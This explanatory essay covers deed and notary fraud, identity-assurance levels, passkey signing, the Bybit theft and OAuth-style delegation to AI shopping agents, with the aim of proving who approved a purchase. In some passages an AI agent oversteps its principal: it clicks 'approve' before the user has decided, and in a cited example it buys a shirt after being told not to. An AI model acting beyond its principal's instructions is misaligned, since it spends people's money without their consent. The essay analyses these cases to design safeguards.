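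Other accounts are no easier to confirm. Brian Maughan, an executive at the title insurer Fidelity National Financial, told Inman (2026), a real-estate news site, a story that combines several similar cases. In it, two "sellers" knew the property well, and their identity documents passed automated checks. When one of them stood up, the video distorted. An employee asked them to take off their glasses and put their hands in front of their faces, and the video kept distorting. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2024 video call in Hallandale Beach, Florida. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Deed Fraud* appears to describe the same case, in which the stolen identity belonged to a missing person. Such attempts probably happen, but these are the ones that somebody noticed, and a successful one would look like an ordinary sale.

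A power of attorney is a document in which an owner lets someone else sign for them. With a forged one, a fraudster can appear before the notary as themselves and show their own license instead of impersonating the owner. The notary doesn't have to investigate whether they have the authority they claim. First American's *2024 Year in Review* (2025), from another title insurer, lists forged powers of attorney among the newer schemes.

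### Careless and complicit notaries

Around 2010, courts and regulators found that American mortgage companies had been mass-producing foreclosure papers. Employees signed sworn statements about loans they had not looked into, and notaries certified signatures they had not witnessed. The practice became known as robo-signing. The signers were real employees and the notaries, who often worked for the same companies, held real commissions, so the practice required no stolen identities or forged stamps.

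A related practice, falsely notarizing foreclosure papers to speed up a sale, reached the Washington Supreme Court in 2013. LexPlug's *Klem v. Washington Mutual Bank* summarizes the case of Dorothy Halstien, an elderly woman with dementia who owed the bank about $75,000 and whose home was worth at least $235,000. After she moved to a nursing facility, the mortgage went unpaid. The company acting as trustee was supposed to run the foreclosure impartially, but it let the bank decide whether to postpone the sale. The court held that both this and the false notarization were unfair or deceptive acts.

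Notaries also take shortcuts on a smaller scale. In Colorado, two thirds of notary misconduct cases involve a signer who was not present, according to state figures that Jones and colleagues cite from a 2015 article. They say the pressure usually comes from a friend who needs a favor because the relative who signed is ill, or from a boss who wants company papers notarized without the signer. The official penalty may not deter notaries much. In Tennessee, a notary who neglects these duties owes the county $100, although an injured owner can also sue for all the resulting damage.

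### Owners who really did sign

A notary can follow every rule and still help someone commit fraud. Jones and colleagues describe a disbarred lawyer in New York who offered homeowners in financial trouble a short sale, in which the lender accepts less than the full debt. The owners did not realize that the papers they signed transferred their homes and left them with the mortgage. The lawyer is accused of obtaining about 40 properties this way and renting many of them out. The AP reported that a grand jury in California indicted three people whose company promised mortgage relief to struggling and often elderly owners. The deal required the owners to transfer their homes to the company, and the state put their losses at $7 million.

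A notary who met any of these owners would have correctly matched their face to their license. If asked whether they were signing willingly, the owners would probably have said yes. Ana's complaint about the warranty is similar. Nobody doubts that the agent was hers or that the instruction came from her, so stronger identity checks would not help her.

### What the statistics count

The most quoted figure is $275 million, the FBI's total for real-estate fraud losses in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) bases it on 12,368 complaints and defines the category as money lost in a real-estate investment or through fraud involving rental or timeshare property. That includes a tenant who pays a deposit on an apartment that doesn't exist, but it may exclude a homeowner whose deed was forged, because each complaint gets only one crime type and identity theft is a separate type. Proof's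 *Real Estate Fraud Hit $275M in 2025* (2026) nevertheless uses the figure to argue for stronger identity checks when a sale closes.

Dividing the 12,368 complaints by the roughly four million homes sold in a year would not give the rate of fraud in home sales, because some of the complaints came from cheated tenants. The trend is also unclear. RISMedia's *FBI Report* (2026) gives losses of $173 million for 2024. Losses then rose 58 percent but remained below the 2022 total of $397 million.

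Surveys of title companies come closer to the subject. ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud Study Report* (2024) drew 783 responses and found that 28 percent of companies had seen at least one attempt to impersonate a seller in 2023. Jones and colleagues repeat this figure in the Virginia report. It measures how many companies met the problem, which depends heavily on how many sales each one handles. If a fraction *p* of sales involve an attempt and a company handles *n* sales, the chance that it sees at least one is

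1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one sale in 10,000 involves attempted fraud, each seller faces the same risk whichever company handles the sale. But a company that handles 3,300 sales a year has a 28 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt in that year, and a company that handles 9,000 has a 59 percent chance.

The survey also found that 19 percent of companies had seen an attempt in April 2024 alone. If attempts struck companies at random at that rate every month, about 92 percent would see one over a year. The gap between 92 and 28 percent could mean that the same companies were hit repeatedly, that attempts were rising fast, or that people remember recent attempts better than older ones.

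In spring 2026, the share of companies reporting seller impersonation reached 59 percent, according to ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud Study* (2026). Only 245 people responded this time. The survey was anonymous, open to any title professional and sponsored by CertifID, which sells fraud protection, according to ALTA's invitation (2026). People who had encountered the fraud had more reason to respond, so some of the increase may come from who took part.

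Most attempts probably fail. Of the companies that saw attempts in 2023, 16 percent paid claims. Fraud and forgery still accounted for 21 percent of title insurers' spending that year, according to Jones and colleagues, but that category also includes forgeries unrelated to notaries.

TACIR found that victims reported 185 dwellings stolen to Tennessee police from 2019 to 2024, or roughly one for every 3,000 home sales. This is the closest figure to a rate of deed fraud, and it fits Maughan's impression that such fraud affects a very small share of sales. But it isn't a failure rate for notaries, because some of the thefts may not have involved a notarized document, and some owners don't yet know they are victims.

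Calculating a fraud rate would require the number of false notarizations and the total number of notarizations over the same period. Nobody has either number, partly because individual notaries keep the journals that record in-person acts, and some states don't require journals. It is also unclear how common deed fraud is overall, so Maryland is setting up a task force to assess it. The task force will convene before the end of 2026, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Understand the Risk of Deed or Title Fraud*.

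### Is remote notarization safer?

None of these figures separates remote notarizations from in-person ones, so they support neither the claim that remote notarization is safer nor the claim that it is more dangerous.

The argument for remote notarization rests on its recording and extra identity checks. Remote notarization also makes the notary harder to impersonate. Anyone can copy a rubber stamp, but a remote notary signs with a digital certificate, and according to Jones and colleagues, a forger would need access to the notary's account with the certificate provider.

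The opposing argument is that video makes it easier to commit fraud at scale. Someone who tries to fool a notary in person has to find an accomplice of about the right age, forge a physical ID card and risk arrest on the spot. Video lets an impostor work from another country, try again after a failure and reuse the same software on the next victim. Criminals can also buy answers to the identity quiz in stolen data, and Jones and colleagues mention a journalist who quickly found all the answers to his own quiz on Google.

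The title industry's advice on remote notarization depends on who picks the notary. Its warnings treat a seller's request for remote signing as a red flag, because a scammer wants to supply the notary. ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud in Real Estate* recommends using a remote notary where state law allows it, but one the title company has vetted.

Fraud counts alone would not show whether remote or in-person notarization has better checks. Owners who live far away are more likely to sign by video, and impostors prefer to target them, so remote notarization could have a worse record even if its checks were better. Fraud can also move from one method to the other, and Proof's chief executive told HousingWire that it is returning to paper. If that is true, stronger remote checks would make in-person notarization look worse without any change in how notaries work. A fair comparison would need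 similar properties and owners, and would have to include frauds discovered years later.

### After a false notarization

A forged deed next goes to the county recording office. In Tennessee, the recording official must record a document that meets the formal requirements, including a complete notarial certificate. Virginia's clerks must do so even if the document looks forged. The rule protects honest sales, which clerks could hold up if they were allowed to reject papers on suspicion. But it means a convincing stamp is often enough to get a forged deed into the public record, where later buyers and lenders will rely on it.

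Some states have added a check at this point. Since January 2026, Illinois has required every county to have a process for referring suspicious deeds to an administrative law judge. Lee County, Florida, began a pilot program in 2023 that let the clerk demand photo identification from the parties to a deed. Police arrested a man after the clerk's office gave them a fake license he had used with a falsified deed. Even so, most feedback from lawyers and the real-estate business was negative.

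An owner who discovers a false deed usually has to sue to quiet title, which means asking a court to declare who owns the property. A forged deed generally transfers nothing, so the owner can recover the property even from a buyer who paid in good faith. But if the owner signed because of a lie about the deal, the deed is usually valid until a court cancels it, and an innocent buyer who acquires the property before then may be able to keep it.

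Virginia's advisers unanimously recommended that victims not have to pay recording fees and transfer taxes to get their names back on the record. They disagreed about a faster procedure. Several groups wanted to let clerks correct the record, but the clerks' representatives thought only a court should order such a change.

There is better evidence that recordings help investigators than that journals do. Fang recovered her title about five weeks after filing an amended complaint that described the video session in detail, and DLA Piper thinks the recording was probably the reason. TACIR argues that journals help investigators too, but a newspaper notice exposed the Graceland scheme and duplicate applications exposed the one in Utah. When someone has forged a notary's stamp, the notary's journal can help only if it has no entry for the document. Where notaries don't have to record every act,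 as in Tennessee, a missing entry would prove little.

### Lessons for other attestations

Several of these frauds failed when someone used contact details that the fraudster had not supplied. In one case that Maughan described, a title company noticed a deed that had changed a property's ownership without any sale. Its staff knew the notary named on the deed and phoned her, and she said the signature was not hers. In another, an impostor was selling a vacant lot in Arizona. The title company compared the seller's contact details with other public data, found discrepancies and reached the real owner. ALTA similarly advises finding the owner's phone number independently and writing to the address on the tax records.

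Any system of attestations could build in both calls by giving the relying party a way to ask the attester "Did you make this statement?" and the principal "Do you know about this?" A digital signature largely automates the call to the attester, as long as nobody has stolen the key. For paper, Jones and colleagues propose alerting notaries whenever someone submits a document bearing their name for recording. Neither measure replaces the call to the principal.

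Adding checks helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a quiz and a face comparison each stop 90 percent of impostors. If their failures were independent, only 1 percent of impostors would pass both. But someone who has bought the victim's personal data, forged a license and prepared a matching face may pass both, so the share of impostors who get through could be close to 10 percent.

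Robo-signing also shows the danger of relying on an attester who works for someone with a stake in the result. If the only record of Ana's approval comes from the company that makes her agent, the dealer and the bank have reason to doubt it, because the company may have something to lose by admitting a mistake. Ana would have the same reason to doubt a record that only the dealer kept.

Finally, an attestation should list the checks that took place. A buyer who sees a deed in the county records may assume that an official examined it, when the official looked only for a notary's certificate and the notary saw only a blurry license. The record of Ana's approval should therefore read "Face matched to the passport chip at 12:04" rather than "Identity verified", so that the bank knows what it is relying on.

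## Tying an approval to an identified person

A signature connects Ana to her purchase through two links. Identity proofing links her legal identity, including her name and date of birth, to an account. Control of a key links the account to a particular signature. When Ana signs in front of a notary, the notary checks her identity and watches her sign in the same meeting. Online, her bank may have checked her passport in 2023 and accept a tap on her phone today, and the dealer relies on the bank for both checks without seeing either.

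Neither link alone is enough to identify who gave an approval. A shop that lets anyone open an account with an email address can tell that the same key is being used again, but not that it belongs to Ana. Even a perfect passport check in 2023 does not show who approved a warranty this afternoon.

### Levels of identity proofing

The usual American standard is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The guidelines are written for federal agencies, but private companies can use them too. They define three identity assurance levels (IALs).

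Each level depends partly on the strength of the applicant's documents. *Fair* evidence comes from an organization, such as a bank or mobile phone company, that followed formal procedures to confirm who the person was. *Strong* evidence, such as an ordinary driver's license, also carries a portrait or other biometric, and its issuer follows written procedures under regular public oversight. *Superior* evidence, such as a passport with a chip, contains data that the issuer has digitally signed, and the issuer must have enrolled the person in an attended session.

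| Level | Documents | How applicants show the documents are theirs | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One fair document that has a portrait or allows a digital check, or one stronger document | A code sent to a confirmed address, a small payment to a linked account, a login to a related account, or a face comparison | Anywhere, with or without staff |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Similar methods, but a code for a strong document has to go by post | Anywhere, with or without staff |
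| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | A comparison of the face or another biometric with the strongest document | On site, with a trained employee in the room or on video at the provider's kiosk |

IAL3 requires no more paperwork than IAL2. It is stronger because it requires a controlled setting, a trained employee and a biometric sample that the provider must keep. The sample is partly for non-repudiation. If Ana later denies that she enrolled, the provider can compare her with it. The personal-history quiz that many remote notaries use is not listed as a way to verify an applicant at any level.

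The label "IAL2" covers very different checks. One applicant might match a live face scan to a passport chip. Another might send in pictures of a license and a bank card, then enter one code sent by post and another sent by phone. If Ana's brother lives with her and can borrow her license, card and phone, he could pass the second check as her, and the notice that "her" proofing had succeeded might go to the mailbox they share. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that relatives can intercept mailed codes, and advise organizations that expect such attacks to offer other methods or add safeguards. They also require the provider to record which route an applicant took and make that information available to relying parties, so a bank that accepts another organization's IAL2 check should ask for it.

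The provider then has to link a key to the person it has just checked, most safely during the same session. If it links the key later, the guidelines require it to confirm that the same person has returned, either by checking a code issued earlier or by comparing a biometric with one from the proofing session. At IAL3, the applicant receives or enrolls the first key on site with an employee present.

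### A passkey approval, step by step

A passkey is a cryptographic key that a person's device or account holds and uses after the person provides a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device or software that holds the key is called an authenticator. *Web Authentication* (2026) sets the rules for using passkeys on websites. It is the third version of a standard from W3C, the main standards body for the web.

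Suppose Ana's bank verified her identity when she opened her account and then registered a passkey on her phone. For a purchase this large, the bank wants her own approval, so it gets the itemized terms from the dealer.

1. *The terms.* The bank writes out exactly what Ana is to approve: "Order 4471. Used van, $15,400. Warranty, non-refundable, $2,000. Total $17,400. Offer ends 3 p.m." Call this text *T*.
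2. *The challenge.* In an ordinary login, the site sends a fresh random number, called the challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old response. Here the bank computes the challenge from the terms and a fresh random number *r*, where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end:

   *c* = H(*r* ‖ *T*)

3. *The origin.* Ana's browser or phone software puts the challenge into a small record, *C*, together with the type of operation and the web address that made the request, known as the origin. A passkey works only for the site that registered it, so a convincing copy of the bank's website at another address cannot obtain a usable signature.
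4. *The gesture.* Ana touches the sensor. The authenticator sets a "user present" flag if somebody physically interacted with it, and a "user verified" flag if it also matched a fingerprint, face, PIN or password. It puts both flags into its own record, *A*, with a hash of the bank's domain name.
5. *The signature.* The authenticator signs the two records together:

   *s* = Sign(private key, *A* ‖ H(*C*))

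6. *The check.* The bank recomputes the challenge from its stored copy of *r* and *T* and compares it with the one in *C*. It also checks the origin, the domain and both flags, makes sure that nobody has used this challenge before, and verifies *s* with Ana's public key.

Any later change to the terms changes the hash and makes the check fail, so Ana's gesture signs only the original terms. The random number also distinguishes this order from another with the same terms.

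Some cryptocurrency wallets already work this way. *Security Considerations for Passkey-Based Web3 Wallets*, by the security company CertiK, traces a transfer through one of them. The wallet hashes the whole transfer, including the recipient, amount and account, and uses the hash as the challenge. CertiK points out that a signature over a purely random challenge proves only that some passkey signed something. If Ana's bank had used an ordinary login challenge, it could show that she was there at 2:14 p.m. but would need other records to show what she was approving.

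A site can request user verification as "required" or "preferred". With "preferred", an authenticator that cannot check a fingerprint or PIN may return a signature after just a touch, so the bank should request "required" and then check the user verification flag in the response. W3C adds that a site should not rely on this flag the first time a passkey sets it, because the site has no reason yet to trust that authenticator's checks. The site should back up that first use with another form of authentication.

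A passkey approval deals well with one of the failures in the opening section, where Ana's agent clicked "approve" in a browser before she had decided, because a click on a web page sets neither flag. The protection is weaker if the agent controls the authenticator. The standard allows authenticators that are only software on an ordinary computer, so if Ana keeps her passkeys in a program on the machine her agent operates, the agent might be able to supply the "gesture" itself. When Ana registers a passkey, the bank can ask for an attestation of the authenticator's make and properties and refuse authenticators it does not trust.

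### What a valid signature leaves open

A passkey does not identify anyone by name. W3C states that user verification gives the site no "concrete identification of the user". Two verified approvals with the same passkey indicate the same user, but that "user" may be several people, because a phone can store more than one person's fingerprints and relatives may know the PIN. If Ana added her brother's fingerprint to her phone so that he could use the maps in the car, he can also approve the warranty, and the record will look the same as if she had done it.

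Many passkeys now depend on an online account as well as a device. According to CertiK, iPhones by default copy passkeys between a person's devices through Apple's iCloud Keychain. The copies are encrypted, but someone who takes over the Apple account gets the passkey too. Authenticators can count signatures to help sites notice a cloned key, but the count stays at zero for keys in iCloud Keychain. The bank can instead check two flags. One, which never changes, shows whether the authenticator allows copies of the key, and the other shows whether the key is currently backed up. The bank could accept a synced passkey for buying groceries but, for buying a van, insist on a key that cannot leave its device.

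Account recovery can bypass the key. Suppose the brother phones the bank, says he is calling on behalf of Ana, who has lost her phone, and persuades an employee to register a new passkey. Every signature he makes with it will be valid. CertiK cites the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which disclosed in 2021 that weaknesses in its text-message codes and recovery process had affected more than 6,000 customers. It also cites research describing how an attacker could make a browser appear not to support passkeys, so that Microsoft's login service falls back to weaker methods such as text-message codes.

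A relying party should therefore check the key's history as well as the signature. A passkey that Ana registered three years ago and has used every week is better evidence than one that someone registered an hour before the purchase, after a call to customer support. At IAL3, the provider keeps a biometric sample that it can compare with whoever asks for the new key.

### When the screen and the signature disagree

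Even if Ana is alone with her phone and nobody else can use it, she may sign something other than what she read. She cannot read a hash, so she has to trust that the software put the same words it showed her into the challenge. In the W3C standard's example of a login, the authenticator displays the account and the website asking for the signature, but no purchase details such as the van or the warranty. Malicious code in the bank's page could show "Van, $15,400" while asking her phone to sign a hash of terms that include the warranty. The standard defines user consent as agreement that includes reading and understanding the prompts, but the flags record only the gesture.

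In the most expensive known example of this problem, thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025. It was the largest such theft on record at the time. Bybit kept the money in an offline ("cold") wallet, and at least three people had to approve each transfer using software from another company, Safe. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers altered what these professional signers saw, so they unknowingly approved the transaction that led to the loss.

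According to DL News, the security firm Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit, and another firm, Verichains, independently reached the same conclusion. Sygnia also found no flaw in the blockchain contracts that controlled the money. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that the attackers seem to have got in through a Safe developer's computer. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group.

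The right people made valid signatures on their own devices, so the attackers did not need to steal a key or impersonate anybody. Requiring three signers did not help, because all three relied on a display that the attackers controlled. An investigator with only the signatures would have concluded that Bybit had authorized the transfer.

### Making the display trustworthy

After the theft, Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* recommended that signers check the raw data of a transaction rather than rely on the screen alone. That is reasonable for an exchange that moves a billion dollars, but Ana cannot be expected to decode a transaction before she buys a van.

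A trusted display decodes the data for her. It is a screen controlled by software that the agent and the merchant cannot change, and its text comes from the same data that is about to be signed. Hardware wallets, the small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, have such screens. Bybit used these wallets, but according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device. A trusted display helps only if a person can and will read what it shows, which is more likely with "Warranty, $2,000, non-refundable" than with a string of code.

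Browsers offer a version of this for payments. Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard that builds on passkeys, has the browser display the payee, the amount and the payment card instead of leaving that to the shop's page. The passkey then signs data that includes those details. Malicious code in the shop's page cannot change the browser's window, so an attacker would have to compromise the browser. But the window would show Ana only the dealer's name and $17,400, with no line for the warranty, so the signed data would be reliable evidence of the total but not that she saw the term she disputes.

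Approving a payment on a separate device can protect Ana if the computer running her agent has been compromised. The bank sends the terms directly to an app on her phone, which displays them and signs their hash. European payment rules already require many online payment approvals to cover a specific amount and payee. The phone adds little if it shows only "Approve login?" or a six-digit code. It also doesn't help if the terms were false before they reached the bank, because both screens will show the same false terms. A person who shops and approves on the same phone has no separate device.

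For a purchase like Ana's, an itemized approval in the bank's phone app looks better than the browser's payment window, as long as the app displays exactly the text it hashes. Here the phone is a trusted surface, meaning a screen outside the agent's control where the principal reads and approves what the key will sign. Payment protocols for agents also use trusted surfaces.

### What Proof specifies and what it promises

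Proof, the online notarization company formerly called Notarize, now sells verified identity for AI agents. In *The Identity Infrastructure for the Internet*, its chief executive, Kinsel (2026), traces its beginnings in 2015 to a botched notarization that nearly wrecked the sale of a company. Proof issues a digital ID after a check at IAL2, and in June 2026 it launched x401, an open protocol that lets a website ask an agent for proof of identity.

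Suppose Ana's agent asks the dealer's website to open an order. Under version 0.2.0 of the protocol in *x401*, which Buchner and Agarwal edited for Proof and the payments company Circle, the website replies with a request for proof, such as an identity credential at a certain assurance level from an issuer the dealer trusts. The agent passes this request, unaltered, to the software that holds Ana's credentials. Ana approves the disclosure, and the agent sends the result to the dealer and tries again to open the order. The request for proof contains a one-time value that lets the dealer reject old results. The dealer should also sign the request, because a malicious site could show an unsigned one to someone else and pass off that person's proof as its own.

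The result shows that someone able to use Ana's credential recently released it for this dealer. It does not show that she agreed to a warranty, because the request protects access to a page or service and does not have to mention the terms of a sale. The dealer could compute the one-time value from the terms, as the bank did with the passkey challenge, but the specification does not require this or make Ana's software display the terms. After a successful check, the dealer may also give the agent a reusable token. The token in the specification's example lasts five minutes, so the agent could make several requests after a single approval by Ana.

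The result also does not have to show that the agent is Ana's. In the first draft, Proof's *x401*, the agent wrote the request and was identified in it. Version 0.2.0 makes identifying the agent optional. Evidence that Ana delegated authority can be sent with the proof, but other protocols define the formats for it. Buchner and Agarwal list one open question as how a person could let an agent pass these checks without approving each one. They suggest Verifiable Intent, the Mastercard and Google standard, as a possible answer.

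Proof's publicity claims more for x401 than the specification provides. In its launch announcement, Proof (2026) claims that x401 binds identity and authorization and that a service verifies the "scope and action" before it proceeds. Kinsel writes that the protocol outlines how agents authorize a specific action within limits that the user can revoke. Version 0.2.0 of the specification leaves both jobs to other formats. Proof's *Identity infrastructure for the agentic internet* claims that no other major framework for agent commerce defines who authorized a credential, which is hard to reconcile with the specification's reliance on Verifiable Intent for delegation.

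These claims fit Proof's commercial services better than its protocol. The launch announcement also describes a transaction-signing service that ties a verified identity to a payment or other data. Proof promises that its Know Your Agent service will tie a person's IAL2 identity to every action an agent takes for them. The product page describes a signed mandate that names the agent, the merchant and the limits, and a record that combines the mandate with the identity check and the transaction details. That record would give Ana's bank much more evidence than it has now.

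According to the same page, the person who authorized the agent signs every one of its actions. This cannot be literally true if Ana is asleep when the agent pays. Software would have to sign with a key under a mandate she approved earlier. The signature would prove that the agent acted under her mandate, but if the mandate was "used van, at most $18,000", it would not settle her dispute with the dealer about the warranty.

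Proof also calls IAL2 the highest American standard for remote identity proofing. This is fair for someone enrolling at home, since IAL3 requires an in-person visit, but the IAL2 label doesn't show which of the allowed routes that person took. Kinsel's prediction that real-estate wire fraud "disappears" once every party has a verified identity is much less plausible. Verified identities would make it harder to pose as a seller, but Bybit's signers were all who they claimed to be and still approved a fraudulent transfer.

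### Proof that some human is involved

Some services don't need to know who Ana is. A ticket seller may only want to stop one buyer from using a thousand bots. A personhood credential lets its holder prove that they are a real person without revealing which one. The issuer checks that each applicant is human and does not already have a credential. In privacy-preserving designs, the holder appears under a different pseudonym at each site, so sites cannot link their records of the same person. A website could request proof of personhood under the x401 specification.

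This anonymity would be a drawback in Ana's dispute, because the dealer could show that a human was behind the order but not whether it was Ana or her brother. If the dealer kept the pseudonym, it could show that the same credential had been used for an earlier order, but not whose credential it was. The credential also would not prove that anyone was watching when the agent paid, because a person may have obtained it months earlier and left it with the agent.

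A compromise would be a credential that hides Ana's name from the dealer but lets the issuer disclose it to a court. The dealer could then trace a disputed order to a legal person. Customers would have less privacy, however, because the issuer would have to be able to link their pseudonyms to their names, and they would have to trust it not to do so without a court order.

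## Passing limited authority to an agent

A passkey approval works only if Ana is there to touch the sensor, and people use agents partly so that they don't have to be there. An agent that shops overnight needs authority it can use without her. The dealer and the bank then need evidence that Ana granted that authority and evidence of what it covered.

### From a consent screen to an access token

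The common way to let a program use an account is OAuth, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Under *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a program can obtain limited access to a service after the account's owner approves it. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft of a later version, gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service an access token, so the printing service never sees the customer's password.

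Suppose Ana connected her agent to her bank on June 1, three weeks before it bought the van.

1. The agent's software sent her browser to the bank with a list of the permissions it needed, which OAuth calls scopes. There was only one, "payments".
2. Ana signed in at the bank and saw a consent screen: "Allow this agent to make payments from your account?"
3. She tapped "Allow", and the bank passed the agent's software a short-lived code through her browser.
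4. The software exchanged the code for an access token, which it attaches to its requests. The bank also gave it a refresh token, which it can trade for new access tokens without involving Ana.
5. On June 22, the agent sent the bank a payment of $17,400 with a current access token. The bank checked that the token was genuine, unexpired and good for payments, and paid.

The refresh token is designed to keep OAuth working while the user is away. Otherwise, a calendar app would stop updating whenever its owner closed the browser. But as a result, the bank's check on June 22 relied on a tap from June 1, before Ana had chosen a van or been offered a warranty. The token proves that someone signed in as Ana once allowed this software to make payments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an ordinary scope such as "email.send" does not specify the task or the recipient,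 and that a token can remain valid after its task has ended.

### Evidence that spans several companies

In an article from The Conversation that Fortune republished in August 2026, Aashis Luitel describes a purchase that goes wrong in this way. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate. The retailer received a valid token, perhaps based on consent the user gave weeks earlier, while the instruction not to buy never left the agent company.

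Luitel lists five conditions for settling such a dispute:

1. A verifiable record ties together the user's account, the agent at a specific time, and the task.
2. The limits are specific to that task.
3. Verifiable links connect the records of the whole transaction.
4. A check takes place before each action.
5. Any later change to the records is detectable.

In the shirt example, the agent company would turn the request into limits that other companies could apply: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and give no other agent the power to buy. The user would approve this version before the agent started, and the company would sign a record of it.

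That would be enough for the shirt, because "buy nothing" is a rule any retailer can follow. It would help Ana only if the translated limits mentioned extras. If the screen had read "One used van. Total up to $18,000. Add-ons allowed", she could have corrected the last line. Ana's signature would also be better evidence than the agent company's, because the company would be vouching for its own translation of her request and may be liable for a mistake.

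Few organizations can trace authority this far even in their own systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which found that 28 percent could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegation and keeping auditable records. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

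### Improving the token

Several extensions to OAuth add evidence that a basic access token lacks. One of them, token exchange, can add the agent's name. A program sends a token service a "subject" token for the person it acts for and, optionally, an "actor" token for itself, and gets a new token back. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation, where the bank cannot tell the agent from Ana, from delegation, where the token names both. With delegation, the bank's records can show "shopping agent, acting for Ana", which would help Ana prove that a particular click was not hers. However, if Ana cancels the original token, the standard doesn't guarantee that the new one will stop working.

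Rich Authorization Requests, an extension from 2023, replace a broad scope with structured details. Instead of "payments", the request could contain:

- purchase: one used van
- payee: a licensed dealer
- maximum total: $18,000
- add-ons: none

Software could then reject the warranty without guessing what Ana meant. But the dealer, the bank and the agent company must all mean the same thing by "add-ons", and there is no widely shared vocabulary for such limits. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an IETF draft, proposes standard token fields for an agent's permitted operation and for evidence of what the user intended.

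Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. Another 2023 extension, known as DPoP, ties the token to a key. The agent's software signs each request with its private key, and the bank accepts the token only with a matching signature, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The bank also gets evidence that the request came from whoever controls the agent's key, though not of why the agent made it.

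Ordinary OAuth opens the consent screen in a browser, which is awkward if the agent runs in a data center and Ana is at work. A related standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets the agent's software contact the bank directly, and the bank asks Ana to approve the request on her phone. As with any approval on a separate device, the request is useful evidence only if it describes the purchase.

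With step-up authentication, if a token is based on a login that is too old or too weak for a large payment, the bank can refuse the request until Ana authenticates again. This would show that she was present on June 22, but a fresh login alone would not show that she approved the van. Yossif (2026), in *PSEA Token Profile*, proposes adding a signed hash of the exact action, which the service recomputes from the action it is about to carry out. Both computers have to write the action identically or the hashes will differ, so the proposal bans decimal numbers, and $17,400 might become 1740000 cents. Yossif notes that this ties the signature to what the service does, not to what the person saw on the screen.

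A bank could combine most of these today, because token exchange, structured details, key-bound tokens, approval on another device and step-up authentication are published standards. Yossif's proposal is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted, and it expires on December 11, 2026.

### A token that the principal signs

In ordinary OAuth, the bank issues the token and Ana signs nothing. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the agent three linked tokens. An identity provider issues an ordinary login token that identifies the user. An agent token identifies the AI system and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out the permissions, the expiry time and a way to revoke them. A dealer who received all three could check that they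 belonged together and that a purchase fell within the permissions.

The proposal also describes how to turn a plain-language request into rules. For example, a user might let an agent read and change the "projectAlpha" folders but no financial ones. A language model drafts the rules, naming the folder "financials2023" as forbidden, and the user corrects and approves them. Conventional software then enforces the rules, so even an agent that obeys a malicious instruction cannot open the forbidden folder. South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too unreliable to use alone, because people and models may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently.

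Rules about resources work better for controlling access to folders than for controlling the purchase of a van. The bank could restrict the agent to one account, one dealer and $18,000, but if the dealer bills the van and the warranty as a single payment, a list of permitted accounts and payees cannot allow one and block the other. That requires a rule about the task, which is harder to write precisely.

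The user's signature on the delegation token proves only that someone used Ana's key, so South and colleagues go too far when they say it ensures that the user "knowingly granted" the permissions. Ana's review of the drafted rules would be better evidence of knowledge, if she actually read them. The design is a proposal, and South and colleagues did not test how reliably models translate permissions, which they left to future work.

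### Chains of agents

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. Each handover should pass on no more authority than the agent already has. If *S* is the set of permitted actions and *t* is the expiry time, every handover has to satisfy

*S*(child) ⊆ *S*(parent) and *t*(child) ≤ *t*(parent)

Suppose Ana's shopping agent hires a negotiating agent, which then tries to hire a payment agent.

| Handover | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expires | Result |
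|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to shopping agent | Search, negotiate, pay | $18,000 | Friday, 6 p.m. | Accept |
| Shopping agent to negotiating agent | Search, negotiate | $16,000 | Thursday, 6 p.m. | Accept |
| Negotiating agent to payment agent | Pay | $17,400 | Thursday, 9 p.m. | Reject |

The handover to the payment agent breaks the rule in three ways. The negotiating agent passed on a power to pay that it did not have, a limit above the $16,000 it could agree to, and an expiry time later than its own, which was 6 p.m. All three terms are within Ana's original limits, so a bank that compared the payment only with her grant would accept it. The bank therefore has to compare each handover with the one before it. The shopping agent has the power to pay, so it could still hire the payment agent itself.

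Standard token exchange can list several agents in a token, but it does not let the bank verify that authority narrowed at every step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and validating the chain of agents. Reece (2026) writes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that any solution should let a company that has never dealt with the agent's company verify the narrowing from the tokens alone, and should prevent any agent along the way from changing whom the chain acts for.

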